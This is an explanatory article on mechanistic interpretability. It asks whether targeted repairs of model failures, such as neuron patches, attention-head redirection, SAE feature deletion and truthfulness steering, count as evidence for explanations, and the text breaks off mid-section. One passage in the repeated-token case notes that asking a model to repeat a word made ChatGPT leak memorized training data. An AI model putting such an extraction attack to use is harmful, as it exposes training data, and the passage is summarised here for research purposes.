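# Targeted repair of model failures as a test of mechanistic understanding

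## What it means to test an explanation by repairing a failure

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, try to work out which internal parts of a neural network produce a behaviour and how they do it. When the behaviour is an error, a good explanation should also suggest a fix. Researchers often present a working fix as evidence that their explanation was right, but they disagree about how strong that evidence is.

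Suppose a language model answers "Sydney" when a user asks for the capital of Australia. A researcher examines the model's internals and concludes that one small component causes the error by retrieving the best-known city of whatever country the question mentions, which overrides the correct answer. The researcher switches the component off. The model now answers "Canberra", and its answers to a few thousand unrelated questions don't change.

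Suppose the explanation is that part P of a model causes failure F. Changing P should then remove F and leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. If the researcher changes P and this happens, they take the explanation as supported. A *repair* is a change aimed at a specific failure and chosen because of a claim about how the model works. A *side effect* is any harm the repair does to behaviour it should have left unchanged.

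This is common practice. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) describes it as a template and cites seventeen papers that fit. Researchers use a heuristic to find a candidate location, run the model and collect its internal values there, edit those values, and count the expected change in behaviour as evidence for the location. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already described the practice, and noted that such an experiment leaves open whether the edit works better where the evidence for the location is stronger, whether it has to be made there, and whether another location would have worked better.

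### The parts of a language model

Nearly all the experiments concern transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a long list of numbers, a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back, so the vector works as a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. If $x$ is this internal state, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write one layer as two additions:

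$$x' = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(x')$$

Because layers only add, a researcher can split the final output into contributions from individual parts.

The attention step consists of *attention heads*, each of which moves information from some positions in the text to others. Alpaca-7B, the model Wang and Veitch study, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 in all. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step works on one position at a time and consists of *neurons*. Each neuron has one set of weights that determines what it responds to and another that determines what it then adds to the state.

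Many neurons are hard to name because they respond to several unrelated things. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to capitalized words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Researchers have therefore turned to *features*, directions in the internal state that they take to stand for concepts and that may be spread over many neurons. They usually find features with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites the state as a sum of a few features drawn from a very large set. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes using many features at once. The reconstruction is never perfect. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a researcher who swaps it in for the original state has therefore altered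 the model before making any intended edit. It is cleaner to keep the original state and add only the difference that the edit makes to the reconstruction.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a piece of information, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's internal state. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, so Mueller and colleagues warn that probing can produce many false positives. A researcher who proposes a *circuit* makes a larger claim, that a particular set of connected parts carries out a task. The standard check is to disable everything outside the circuit and see whether the model still does the task.

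A *localization* is a claim that a behaviour depends on particular parts. A *mechanistic explanation* also includes how those parts produce the behaviour. In the Sydney case, "this head is responsible" is a localization, and "this head fetches the best-known city" is the beginning of an explanation.

### Four ways to intervene

*Ablation* removes a part's contribution, either by setting its output to zero or by replacing that output with its average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for most internal values. Both forms remove everything the part was carrying, including information unrelated to the failure.

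*Activation patching* is more selective. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrite one chosen part with its saved value, and check whether the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris". The two prompts share the same language, grammar and type of question, so any shift must come from parts that deal with the landmark.

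Copying values from a successful run into a failed one shows which parts are enough to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way shows which parts the behaviour needs. These can be different parts. If a behaviour needs both A and B, damaging either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but damaging only one has no effect. Real models contain the second arrangement, with "backup" heads that are normally idle and take over when a researcher disables the usual ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup replaced about 70 per cent of the lost contribution.

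*Steering* adds a direction to the internal state while the model runs, turning $x$ into $x + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers often compute $v$ by subtracting the average state on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set. They may also take $v$ from an SAE, or clamp an SAE feature to a fixed value. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so the effect ends when the researcher stops intervening.

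*Weight editing* changes the parameters themselves, so the effect lasts. The researcher picks a subset of the weights, trains them on examples of the desired behaviour and freezes the others. One economical version is low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves a large weight matrix in place and learns a small correction to it. Take the matrix $W$ that converts the outputs $o$ of a layer's heads into what they add to the state. The smallest such correction consists of two vectors, $a$ and $b$:

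$$(W + b\,a^{\top})\,o = Wo + \langle a, o\rangle\, b$$

Written out like this, the edit looks much like steering, because it adds the direction $b$ at a strength that depends on how strongly the current head outputs match $a$. Wang and Veitch use this to confine a weight edit to chosen heads. They replace $b$ with $Wb$ and force all entries of $b$ to zero except those belonging to the chosen heads, so the edit can write to the state only through them. Training then searches for the best edit that meets this constraint. Without this search, a weak result might only mean that the researcher had picked a poor edit for the right location.

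### When a success counts as evidence

The Sydney repair worked, and the explanation predicted that it would. That is not yet enough to call it good evidence, because the repair might have worked anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the point exact. In the odds form, which Arbital's *Bayes' rule* sets out, it reads:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{success if the explanation is true})}{P(\text{success if the explanation is false})}$$

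Two invented cases show how much the strength of the evidence depends on the probability that the repair would work even if the explanation were false. In the first, the researcher retrains a large share of the model until the "Sydney" error disappears. This would very probably work if the explanation were true, say with probability 0.95. But retraining on that scale removes most errors whatever their cause, so suppose the probability is still 0.90 if the explanation is false. The ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. A reader who thought the explanation as likely true as false would move from 50 per cent to about 51.

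In the other case, the researcher names one head out of 1,024 in advance and changes only that head. The probability of success if the explanation is true is again 0.95. Switching off a wrongly chosen head would hardly ever change "Sydney" to "Canberra" without affecting anything else, so we can set the probability of success at 0.05 if the explanation is false. The ratio of these probabilities is 19, which moves the same reader from 50 per cent to 95, and a more sceptical reader from 20 per cent to 83. The two cases differ as evidence only because success would have been less likely here if the explanation were false.

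The philosopher Deborah Mayo sets a similar requirement without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. In *Severe Testing* (2019), she argues that a conjecture has not passed a severe test if researchers retain it after doing little or nothing that would have refuted it.

But the explanation could be false in more than one way. The head might handle city names in general, or the error might be so fragile that almost any disturbance removes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. A repair may undermine only some of them. If it leaves unrelated answers intact, that counts against the idea that the researcher has just disturbed the whole model, but it counts against the idea that the head handles all city names only if some of those unrelated questions were about cities.

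Nobody knows these probabilities for a real model, but researchers can estimate the important one with a *matched control*, which applies the same kind and size of intervention where, according to the explanation, it should not work. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) proposes counting only the excess over such a control. The excess is the effect of the intended intervention minus the effect of one built by the same procedure but without using the specific thing under test. If intervening on random heads fixes the error about as often as intervening on the chosen head, the excess is near zero, even if the repair looked impressive by itself.

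The estimate also depends on how many heads the researcher tried and which results they reported. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask for a stable causal unit, predictable effects and clear criteria for success or failure before anyone treats debugging as a test. A simple calculation supports these requirements. Suppose each wrong head has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the researcher tries twenty of them and reports whichever one works. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 64 per cent, and the ratio of 19 falls to about 1.5.

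### Controlling, causing and working as described

Saying that an explanation is right can mean several things, and a repair does not support them all equally. Someone who fixes the Sydney error might conclude that the head *can control* the answer, meaning that changing the head changes the model's output. They might conclude that the head *normally causes* the error, meaning that its activity produces "Sydney" when nobody intervenes. Or they might conclude that the head *works as described*, by fetching the best-known city.

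A successful repair comes close to proving control, at least on the prompts the researcher tried. Inferring normal cause from control is less secure than it looks. Lamsiyah and colleagues use a state of three numbers to illustrate an argument from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023). On input A the state is (2, 0, 1), and on input B it is (0, 0, 0). The rest of the model computes its output by adding the second and third numbers, so A gives 1 and B gives 0. The first number differs between the inputs, but the rest of the model doesn't use it. The second could change the output but is zero in both runs, so only the third causes the normal difference in output.

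Suppose we patch from A into B along the direction that mixes the first two numbers equally, $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$. The difference between the states, projected onto $v$, is (1, 1, 0), so B's state becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output becomes 1, the same as A's. If 1 were the right answer and 0 the error, this would count as a repair. But the patch did not change the third number, which is responsible for the difference in output in the unmodified model. Instead, it used a difference in a number that does not affect the model's output to change another number that the model was not using. Makelov and colleagues show that the smallest kind of weight edit can succeed in the same way.

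The opposite mistake is also possible. A head may produce an answer and still seem dispensable under ablation, because a backup component compensates for its loss.

Even if the head normally causes the error, it may not do so by the described mechanism. Sydney is both the best-known and the most populous city in Australia, so the head could be retrieving a country's best-known city or its most populous one. Switching it off would give "Canberra" either way, so the repair alone cannot distinguish the two mechanisms. To do that, the researcher needs a country where the two cities differ, such as Brazil, where the first mechanism should produce Rio de Janeiro and the second São Paulo.

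Published work often conflates these claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They say that a successful steering experiment finds a "control handle", and that further evidence is needed to claim that the model itself computes with the concept. Eftekharizadeh summarises a similar warning as "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used".

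Researchers have drawn three different lessons about repair. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, hold that practical success is evidence that an insight reflects how the model behaves rather than an artefact of the analysis. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that the behaviour resides where the edit was made, so the edit shows only that the behaviour can be controlled. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2025), as Joshi and colleagues summarize them, would judge interpretability work by its results on well-chosen tasks, regardless of how good the explanation behind it is.

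## The view that a successful repair supports the explanation

Researchers who treat a successful repair as evidence for an explanation argue that their other evidence can mislead. An explanation of a neural network usually comes from an analysis tool, which can produce a tidy pattern that has little to do with how the model works. Such a pattern, called an artefact, may reflect the prompts the researcher chose or an assumption built into the tool. Studying the pattern more closely won't reveal this, because the same tool and prompts will produce it again. Attempting a repair might, because the researcher has to change the model itself, and changing a part unrelated to the error will usually leave the error in place.

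A repair also commits the researcher to a prediction. In 2020, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* attributed misleading conclusions in the field to researchers relying on unverified intuitions, and proposed a framework for falsifiable hypotheses. The claim that changing a particular neuron will fix a particular failure is such a hypothesis, because anyone with access to the model can test it.

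Orgad and colleagues also argue that applications would give interpretability a check on mistaken ideas that it now lacks. In most of machine learning, a new method has to beat established benchmarks, so a mistaken idea soon leads to poor scores. Interpretability has no agreed equivalent, and reviewers can accept a paper for the novelty of its method without asking for any application.

Besides a fix that works, Orgad and colleagues ask for a faithful explanation, meaning that intervening on the parts it names produces the predicted changes and leaves unrelated behaviour alone. In their example, a researcher who has found the component that compares two items in a list-sorting model should be able to make the model swap two specific items in its output. This is a harder test than breaking the model, because almost any damage can stop a model from sorting, but very few interventions will swap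 the third and fifth items and leave the others in place. They would also check whether the finding carries over to other architectures and model sizes, and whether the named component explains the behaviour better than the alternatives do.

Stephen Casper made a related demand three years earlier in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (2023). Casper pointed to a dataset of 5,199 interpretability papers and to a "significant gap" between that work and engineering applications, and asked whether the research should be producing more helpful tools if its purpose is to help align highly capable AI systems. The demand was modest, since Casper explained in the comments that engineering relevance meant things like "fairly simple debugging work". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that useful tools might be missing because they depend on other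 components that nobody has built yet. That is a good reason not to count a lack of repairs against an explanation, but it does not affect the claim that a successful repair supports the explanation.

Others have since taken up the idea. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) treats intervention as a fundamental goal of interpretability and as a way to evaluate its methods. Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability could serve as a richer form of model evaluation if we trusted it, and repairs are one way to build that trust. In August 2025, Potts wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the number of success stories was "rising fast", although researchers in the field were still used to responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal.

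How much a success story supports an explanation depends on its details, and three published repairs differ a good deal in this respect.

### A model that fails to repeat a word

When asked to repeat a single word many times, some language models eventually stop and produce unrelated text. Nasr and colleagues described this failure in 2023 and found that it could make ChatGPT reveal passages memorized from its training data. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced the failure to something models do on ordinary text.

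In many language models, attention heads put disproportionate attention on the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink and think it helps the model write fluently, because a head can put spare attention there with little effect on the output.

Yona and colleagues found that LLaMA-2, Meta's 2023 model, creates the sink in two steps. The first attention layer marks the first token. The layer's heads tend to attend to tokens other than the current one, but a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token has to attend to itself. This gives it an internal state clearly different from that of every later token. A single neuron in the next layer then responds to the mark and adds very large values to the first token's state, and these values attract attention in later layers.

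Long repetition produces the same mark. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, one for each token it attends to. Take a prompt with $k$ ordinary tokens followed by $n$ copies of one word. LLaMA-2 encodes position in the weights and not in the vectors, so in the first layer every copy contributes the same vector $v$. If $p_n$ is the share of attention that goes to the ordinary tokens and $u$ is their average vector, the output at the last copy is

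$$(1-p_n)\,v + p_n\,u.$$

For a word that stands alone, the output is just $v$. The two outputs therefore differ only to the extent that $p_n$ is above zero. Suppose no ordinary token can get more than $c$ times the attention of one copy. Then

$$p_n \le \frac{kc}{kc+n},$$

which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. With five ordinary tokens and $c = 20$, they could still hold two-thirds of the attention after 50 copies, but no more than 9 per cent after 1,000. Yona and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the whole transformer. They also checked it in LLaMA-2, where the first layer's output for a word at the end of a long repetition came close to its output for the same word alone.

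So the first layer marks the repeated words as if each were the first token, the neuron adds its large values to all of them, and sinks form throughout the text in the later layers. This takes from about 450 repetitions in LLaMA-1 to 4,000 in Llama 3. When Yona and colleagues set the responsible neurons to zero, the large values fell sharply at both the first token and the repeated ones.

That result also shows why zeroing the neuron is the wrong repair. Zeroing removes the sink at the first token, which the model needs. The patch by Yona and colleagues leaves the neuron's value at the first token unchanged. While the model reads the prompt, the patch records the neuron's value at the second token, where no sink belongs, and copies it to every later position. It then holds the neuron at that value for each generated token. The explanation therefore determined which neuron to change, what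 value to give it and which position to leave alone.

Yona and colleagues ran five standard benchmarks before and after the patch to check for side effects. LLaMA-2's scores changed by between −0.18 and +0.97 points. LLaMA-1 lost 1.83 points on TruthfulQA and changed by at most 0.26 on the others. Mistral-7B got worse on all five, by 0.48 to 1.11 points. Yona and colleagues call the changes negligible. That seems right for LLaMA-2, but Mistral-7B's consistent losses suggest a small but real decline.

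If the explanation is right, we should expect small changes, since on ordinary text the neuron is already barely active after the first token and the patch has little to alter. But a patch that did nothing would also pass these benchmarks. The evidence that this patch fixes the failure is qualitative. Yona and colleagues show examples of LLaMA-1 diverging, including one in which it stops repeating the word "poem" and writes an essay about the industrialization of the United States, and they report that the patch prevents this. They don't give a success rate over a larger set of prompts.

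The patch also tests only part of the explanation. Suppressing the neuron should stop the divergence no matter what activates it, so a successful repair supports the claim about the neuron but provides little evidence about the first attention layer. Yona and colleagues found the detailed behaviour of that layer only in LLaMA-2, yet they also applied the patch to LLaMA-1 and Mistral.

Another prediction does test the first layer. If that layer detects the absence of other tokens, and long repetition is only one way to cause it to make an error, then some inputs without any repetition should cause the same error. Someone who thought that repetition itself was the problem would have no reason to expect this. Yona and colleagues looked for such inputs and found some in which tokens after the first acquired the same abnormally large values. A patch to the neuron should still work on these inputs,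 but a filter that blocks long runs of one word would miss them.

This confirms what the explanation implied about the model's internal state. The explanation's implications for behaviour are less certain, because Yona and colleagues did not measure how often such inputs succeed as an attack. The explanation is also incomplete: nobody has identified why repeating certain words never produces a sink in LLaMA-2, and it is still unclear how a sink leads a model to release its training data.

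### Making one circuit behave like another

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repaired a failure using an explanation that other researchers had developed for a different task in a smaller model. That explanation, by Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022), describes how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went home, and Tom gave a ring to". The right answer is "Anna", the name that occurs only once. Some attention heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice. *Inhibition heads* then signal that "Tom" should be avoided, so *mover heads*, which copy whatever they attend to into the output, attend to "Anna".

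Merullo and colleagues found the same circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium, along with a *negative mover head* that makes the model less likely to output whatever the head attends to. They then gave the model a task that looks quite different, in which the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours but picked the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 33 per cent.

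To compare the circuits, they took the most important 2 per cent of heads for each task, which gave 32 heads in all, 25 of them in both circuits. Circuits for different tasks do not always overlap this much. A circuit for completing a range of years, in which the second year must be later than the first, shared only 4 of its 18 components with the circuit for the colour task.

The seven heads that differed helped locate the problem. Three were *content gatherer* heads, which the colour task relied on to pass the mover heads information about which object the question concerned. When Merullo and colleagues stopped these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35 per cent, close to guessing. When they did the same to three random heads from the same layers, accuracy stayed at 49.9 per cent. The other four were the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head, which helped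 only in the name task. In the colour task, the inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all three colours, suppressing the right answer along with the wrong ones. The negative mover head was nearly inactive.

If that diagnosis is correct, these four heads should help once they attend only to the wrong colours. Merullo and colleagues forced each head to split its attention evenly between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent, and the model made no new mistakes. Accuracy was 81.5 per cent when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1 per cent when they changed only the negative mover head.

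But Merullo and colleagues had to know which colours were wrong to direct the heads at them. The repair therefore works only on questions whose answers are already known, and they present it as a proof of concept. Relying on known answers also makes the rise in accuracy weaker evidence for the explanation than it looks. The negative mover head makes the model less likely to output whatever the head attends to, so pointing it at both wrong colours would help even if the colour task and the name task had nothing else in common.

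The changes in the later layers are better evidence. In the name task, inhibition heads change what the mover heads attend to. If the two tasks share this mechanism, redirecting the inhibition heads in the colour task should reduce the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours. Merullo and colleagues checked this on the 496 questions the model had already answered correctly, so that any change would not just reflect new correct answers. The mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 per cent on average, while their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7 per cent. The mover heads' contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled. Across all the heads the researchers had not modified, those that had mattered most for the answer beforehand tended to gain most, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

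If an arbitrary change happened to raise accuracy, we would have no particular reason to expect it to work through the mover heads. But any strong signal about the wrong colours might have had this effect, whichever heads carried it. Pointing randomly chosen heads from the same layers at the wrong colours would test this. Merullo and colleagues used random heads to test the content gatherers but describe no such comparison for the repair.

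The repair also does not explain why the inhibition heads get a poor signal. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the model identifies which object the question is about too late for the inhibition heads to use that information. This is plausible, since the heads that identify the object sit in roughly the same layers as the inhibition heads, but the experiment tests only what the inhibition heads can do with a good signal.

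*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) takes this finding as evidence that circuit reuse can occur, but warns against assuming either reuse or its failure in a new setting. It also notes that its own two tasks both end in a yes-or-no answer, so they might share the handling of the answer rather than the weighing of evidence before it. The same doubt applies to the names and colours tasks, which both end by copying a word from the prompt. Merullo and colleagues could accept this with little change to their claim, since they conclude that the shared part is a general routine for choosing one of several candidates and copying it.

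### Deleting the features that people judged irrelevant

In the third case, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used human readers to decide which parts to remove to improve a model, rather than restoring a known circuit. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, they call this method SHIFT, for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming.

Marks and colleagues built a classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and trained it to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. A classifier can do equally well on such data by learning profession or gender, and this one relied mostly on gender. They then tested it on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. It named the right profession 61.9 per cent of the time overall, but only 24.4 per cent of the time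 in the group where it did worst.

The repair began with a search for the SAE features that the classifier depended on. In principle, the importance of a feature $f$ for an input $x$ is the change in the classifier's error when the researcher sets the feature to zero:

$$\text{effect}(f) = m(x \mid f = 0) - m(x),$$

where $m$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Running the model again for each of the many thousands of features would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive the error is to small changes in each feature. This left a circuit of 67 features.

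For each of the 67 features, they then looked at the passages of ordinary text that activated it most strongly and at the words whose probabilities changed most when they removed it. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women, and set those 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the original one-sided data with those features still set to zero.

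The table gives their results on the balanced set, in per cent. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so the ideal there is 50.

| Classifier | Basis for choosing what to remove | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | nothing removed | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | human judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | human judgement | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
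| 55 features removed | gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed | gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | nothing removed | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

After retraining, SHIFT came within three points of a classifier that had learned from balanced data, although SHIFT never used any such data.

The repair depended on human judgements. Gender and profession coincided perfectly in the training data, so no statistic computed from the training labels could show which of them the classifier was supposed to learn. People who understood the task had to supply that information, and they could apply it only if they interpreted the features correctly. If a feature that seemed to respond to feminine pronouns had really responded to hospital vocabulary, deleting it would have made the classifier worse at recognizing nurses. The people interpreting the features also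 made their choices without the balanced data, so the result on that data was a real test of their interpretations.

Marks and colleagues tried to run the same procedure on neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. They then picked the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender, using gender labels from the balanced set that SHIFT did not have. Ablating these neurons gave a worst-group accuracy of only 41.5 per cent, compared with 62.9 per cent for features chosen in the same way and 76.0 per cent for features chosen by people. Of the 34.5 points between neurons and SHIFT, about 21 are therefore associated with using features and about 13 with using human judgement. This division is rough, because Marks and colleagues set the features to zero but replaced the neurons' values with averages.

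People did better than the labels, which is a little surprising. This may be because the features most useful for predicting gender also carried some information about profession, which a reader might notice but a ranking by gender would not show.

The table doesn't compare the readers' deletions with random ones. The readers deleted 55 of the circuit's 67 features (82 per cent), and deleting 55 at random might also have weakened the classifier's reliance on gender. A random deletion would on average have removed about ten of the 12 features that the readers judged relevant, which might have hurt accuracy on profession. But only running the comparison would show how much of the improvement depends on reading the features correctly.

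### SHIFT without the human reader

Some of the same researchers soon found that they could take the human out. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, wanted to turn SHIFT into an automatic measure of how good an SAE is, and people are too slow for that. They scored each SAE by how much of the possible improvement its repair achieved:

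$$S = \frac{A_{\text{repaired}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy on the intended task, and $A_{\text{balanced}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. On this scale, the profession accuracy in the original experiment is (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

They chose features in two ways. One stayed close to the original. They took the features that contributed most to the biased classifier and asked a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to stand in for the human reader and pick out those unrelated to profession. The other did not involve reading at all. They trained a probe to predict gender and ranked each feature by

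$$(d \cdot P)\,(\bar{a}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\text{neg}}),$$

where $d$ is the direction the feature adds to the model's state, $P$ is the probe's weights, and the second bracket is the difference in the feature's average activity between the two genders. A feature ranks high if it pushes the probe strongly and is also more active for one gender than for the other.

Scores with and without the language model's filter correlated at 0.81, and Karvonen and colleagues concluded that the fast version without the filter is a good proxy for the original method. This challenges the use of SHIFT as evidence for understanding, because if the repair works about as well when nobody interprets the features, its success can't show that the interpretations were right.

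The correlation is a weaker challenge than it appears. It was measured across SAEs, and it means that SAEs which scored well without the filter usually scored well with it. It would be just as high if the filter had halved or doubled every score, so it doesn't show that interpretation adds nothing to any particular repair. The language model was also a mediocre substitute for a person. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, its agreement with human labels was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, and it often rated features as unrelated to a concept when they were related.

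The version without a judge also depends on gender labels, which the original task ruled out, so someone has to know in advance that gender is the problem. SHIFT was designed for cases where nobody knows what the classifier has picked up until they read its features.

They also found that the language model judged that most of the features the gender probe selected were interpretable, which helps the defenders of SHIFT. So a person could recognize most of the features responsible for the repair, even when nobody interprets them. That supports the idea that SAE features correspond to human concepts, though it doesn't support any individual interpretation of a feature.

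Follow-up work has mostly kept the automatic version. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made it one of eight measures in *SAEBench*, a benchmark covering more than 200 SAEs, where the procedure typically removes 20 features. They argue that setting features to zero is a stricter test than steering, because a researcher can often change a model's behaviour by pushing a few important features hard, but zeroing removes a concept completely only if the researcher has found every feature that represents it. They also report that methods without SAEs did better on several of the benchmark's tasks. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used the same procedure to test whether combining several SAEs helps. A survey from July 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, still describes SHIFT as a method in which a person inspects the features and removes the irrelevant ones.

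Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tested how the quality of the SAE affects the repair. Ordinary SAEs often miss rare concepts, so they gave theirs extra training on text similar to the biographies. This raised worst-group accuracy after the repair from 76.0 to 88.5 per cent without retraining the classifier. When they cut an ordinary SAE to an eighth of its features, accuracy after the repair was only 48.6 per cent, and extra training on relevant text raised it to 78.8. These results are what we would expect if the repair works by removing the features that stand for gender, since it should then get worse when many of those features are missing and better when the SAE represents them more fully.

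However, their comparison has a flaw. Muhamed and colleagues used gender labels rather than human readers to choose features. Yet their baseline of 76.0 is the figure Marks and colleagues obtained with human readers, and five other rows also match the earlier results to the decimal. They appear to have copied these figures. If so, the gain of 12.5 points combines the effect of a better SAE with the effect of a different way of choosing features. Comparisons among the results for the reduced SAE, which are new, don't have this problem.

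### Predictions beyond the fix

In all three cases, the explanation determined the fix. Yona and colleagues needed their explanation to know which neuron to suppress and where to leave it alone, Merullo and colleagues to know which heads to redirect, and Marks and colleagues to know which features to delete. Each choice could have been wrong, so each success is some evidence for the explanation behind it.

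An explanation gains more support when it also correctly predicts something that the fix did not aim at. By Bayes' rule, each new result multiplies the odds that the explanation is true by the probability of that result if the explanation is true, divided by its probability if the explanation is false. Both probabilities must take the earlier results into account. In the colour task, the researchers used the answer key, so accuracy was likely to rise anyway. With invented numbers, suppose the probability of a rise was 95 per cent if the explanation is true and 80 per cent if it is false. The ratio is about 1.2, which raises a reader's confidence in the explanation from 50 to 54 per cent. Now suppose the mover heads were 90 per cent likely to change as predicted if the explanation is true, but only 30 per cent likely if it is false. This ratio is 3, and the two results together raise the reader's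 confidence to 78 per cent, with most of the increase coming from heads that the researchers never touched.

The inputs without repetition play the same role for the first explanation, and they matter more there because the evidence for the fix is only qualitative. SHIFT has no equally separate prediction. Its main support is that the readers chose the features before they saw how the classifier performed on the balanced data.

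The figures of 0.80 and 0.30 are guesses, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. Estimating them would require matched controls. Critics of this view have found that interventions at the wrong places sometimes work just as well.

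## The view that a successful repair shows control, not understanding

Critics accept that repairs like these work, but object that a large network can usually reach the same output in many ways, so success at the predicted place may reveal little about that place. This is plausible for a transformer, because later layers receive only the sum of earlier contributions, not where each one came from. If adding a certain vector makes the model answer "Canberra", any part that can write something close to that vector can produce the answer, whether or not it contributed to the wrong answer, "Sydney".

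On this view, a repair shows that a part of the model can control the output, but not that it normally produces the behaviour. People still commonly draw the second conclusion. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes steering as "a causality test for probes", meaning a way to confirm that a model uses the information a probe can read.

### Sixteen heads for truthfulness

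Wang and Veitch tested the inference on a well-known repair from *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which made a language model more truthful by steering a small number of attention heads. On Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA that Stanford researchers trained to follow instructions, the share of truthful answers rose from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. The paper does not claim to explain mechanistically what the intervention does. But the method selects heads from which probes can read truthfulness, so it is natural to take its success as evidence that those heads encode truthfulness.

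Wang and Veitch repeated the procedure on Alpaca-7B with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They recorded the output of each of the model's 1,024 heads after it had read a question with a true or a false answer, and trained one probe per head to tell the two apart. They kept the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these they computed a direction $\theta_h$, the average output on true answers minus the average on false ones, scaled by how much the head's output normally varies along that line. They then added this direction whenever the model wrote a token. In a layer with state $r$ and head outputs $o$, the new state is

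$$r' = r + Wo + \alpha \sum_{h \in S} W_h\,\theta_h,$$

where $S$ is the set of chosen heads, $\alpha$ is the strength, and $W_h$ is the part of the matrix $W$ that converts head $h$'s output into what it adds to the state.

Wang and Veitch used two language models trained as judges to score the answers, one for truthfulness and one for informativeness, and multiplied the scores. Truthfulness alone would not be enough, because a model that declines every question gives no false answers.

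As a control, they then picked 16 heads at random, computed directions for them in the same way, and tried a range of strengths, repeating the whole procedure 16 times. The chosen heads did much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering the random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. This looks like the kind of evidence that defenders of repair ask for, since the same procedure worked at the predicted place and failed elsewhere.

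But Wang and Veitch suspected that the comparison was unfair to the random heads. The same recordings had determined both which heads to steer and in which direction. If a probe does badly on a head, the averages for true and false answers probably differ mostly by noise, so subtracting one from the other gives a poor direction. The random heads had therefore received worse edits, and steering them could fail even if a better direction would have worked.

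To separate the two, they searched for the best edit at each place. They used the rank-one weight edit described earlier, which can be written head by head:

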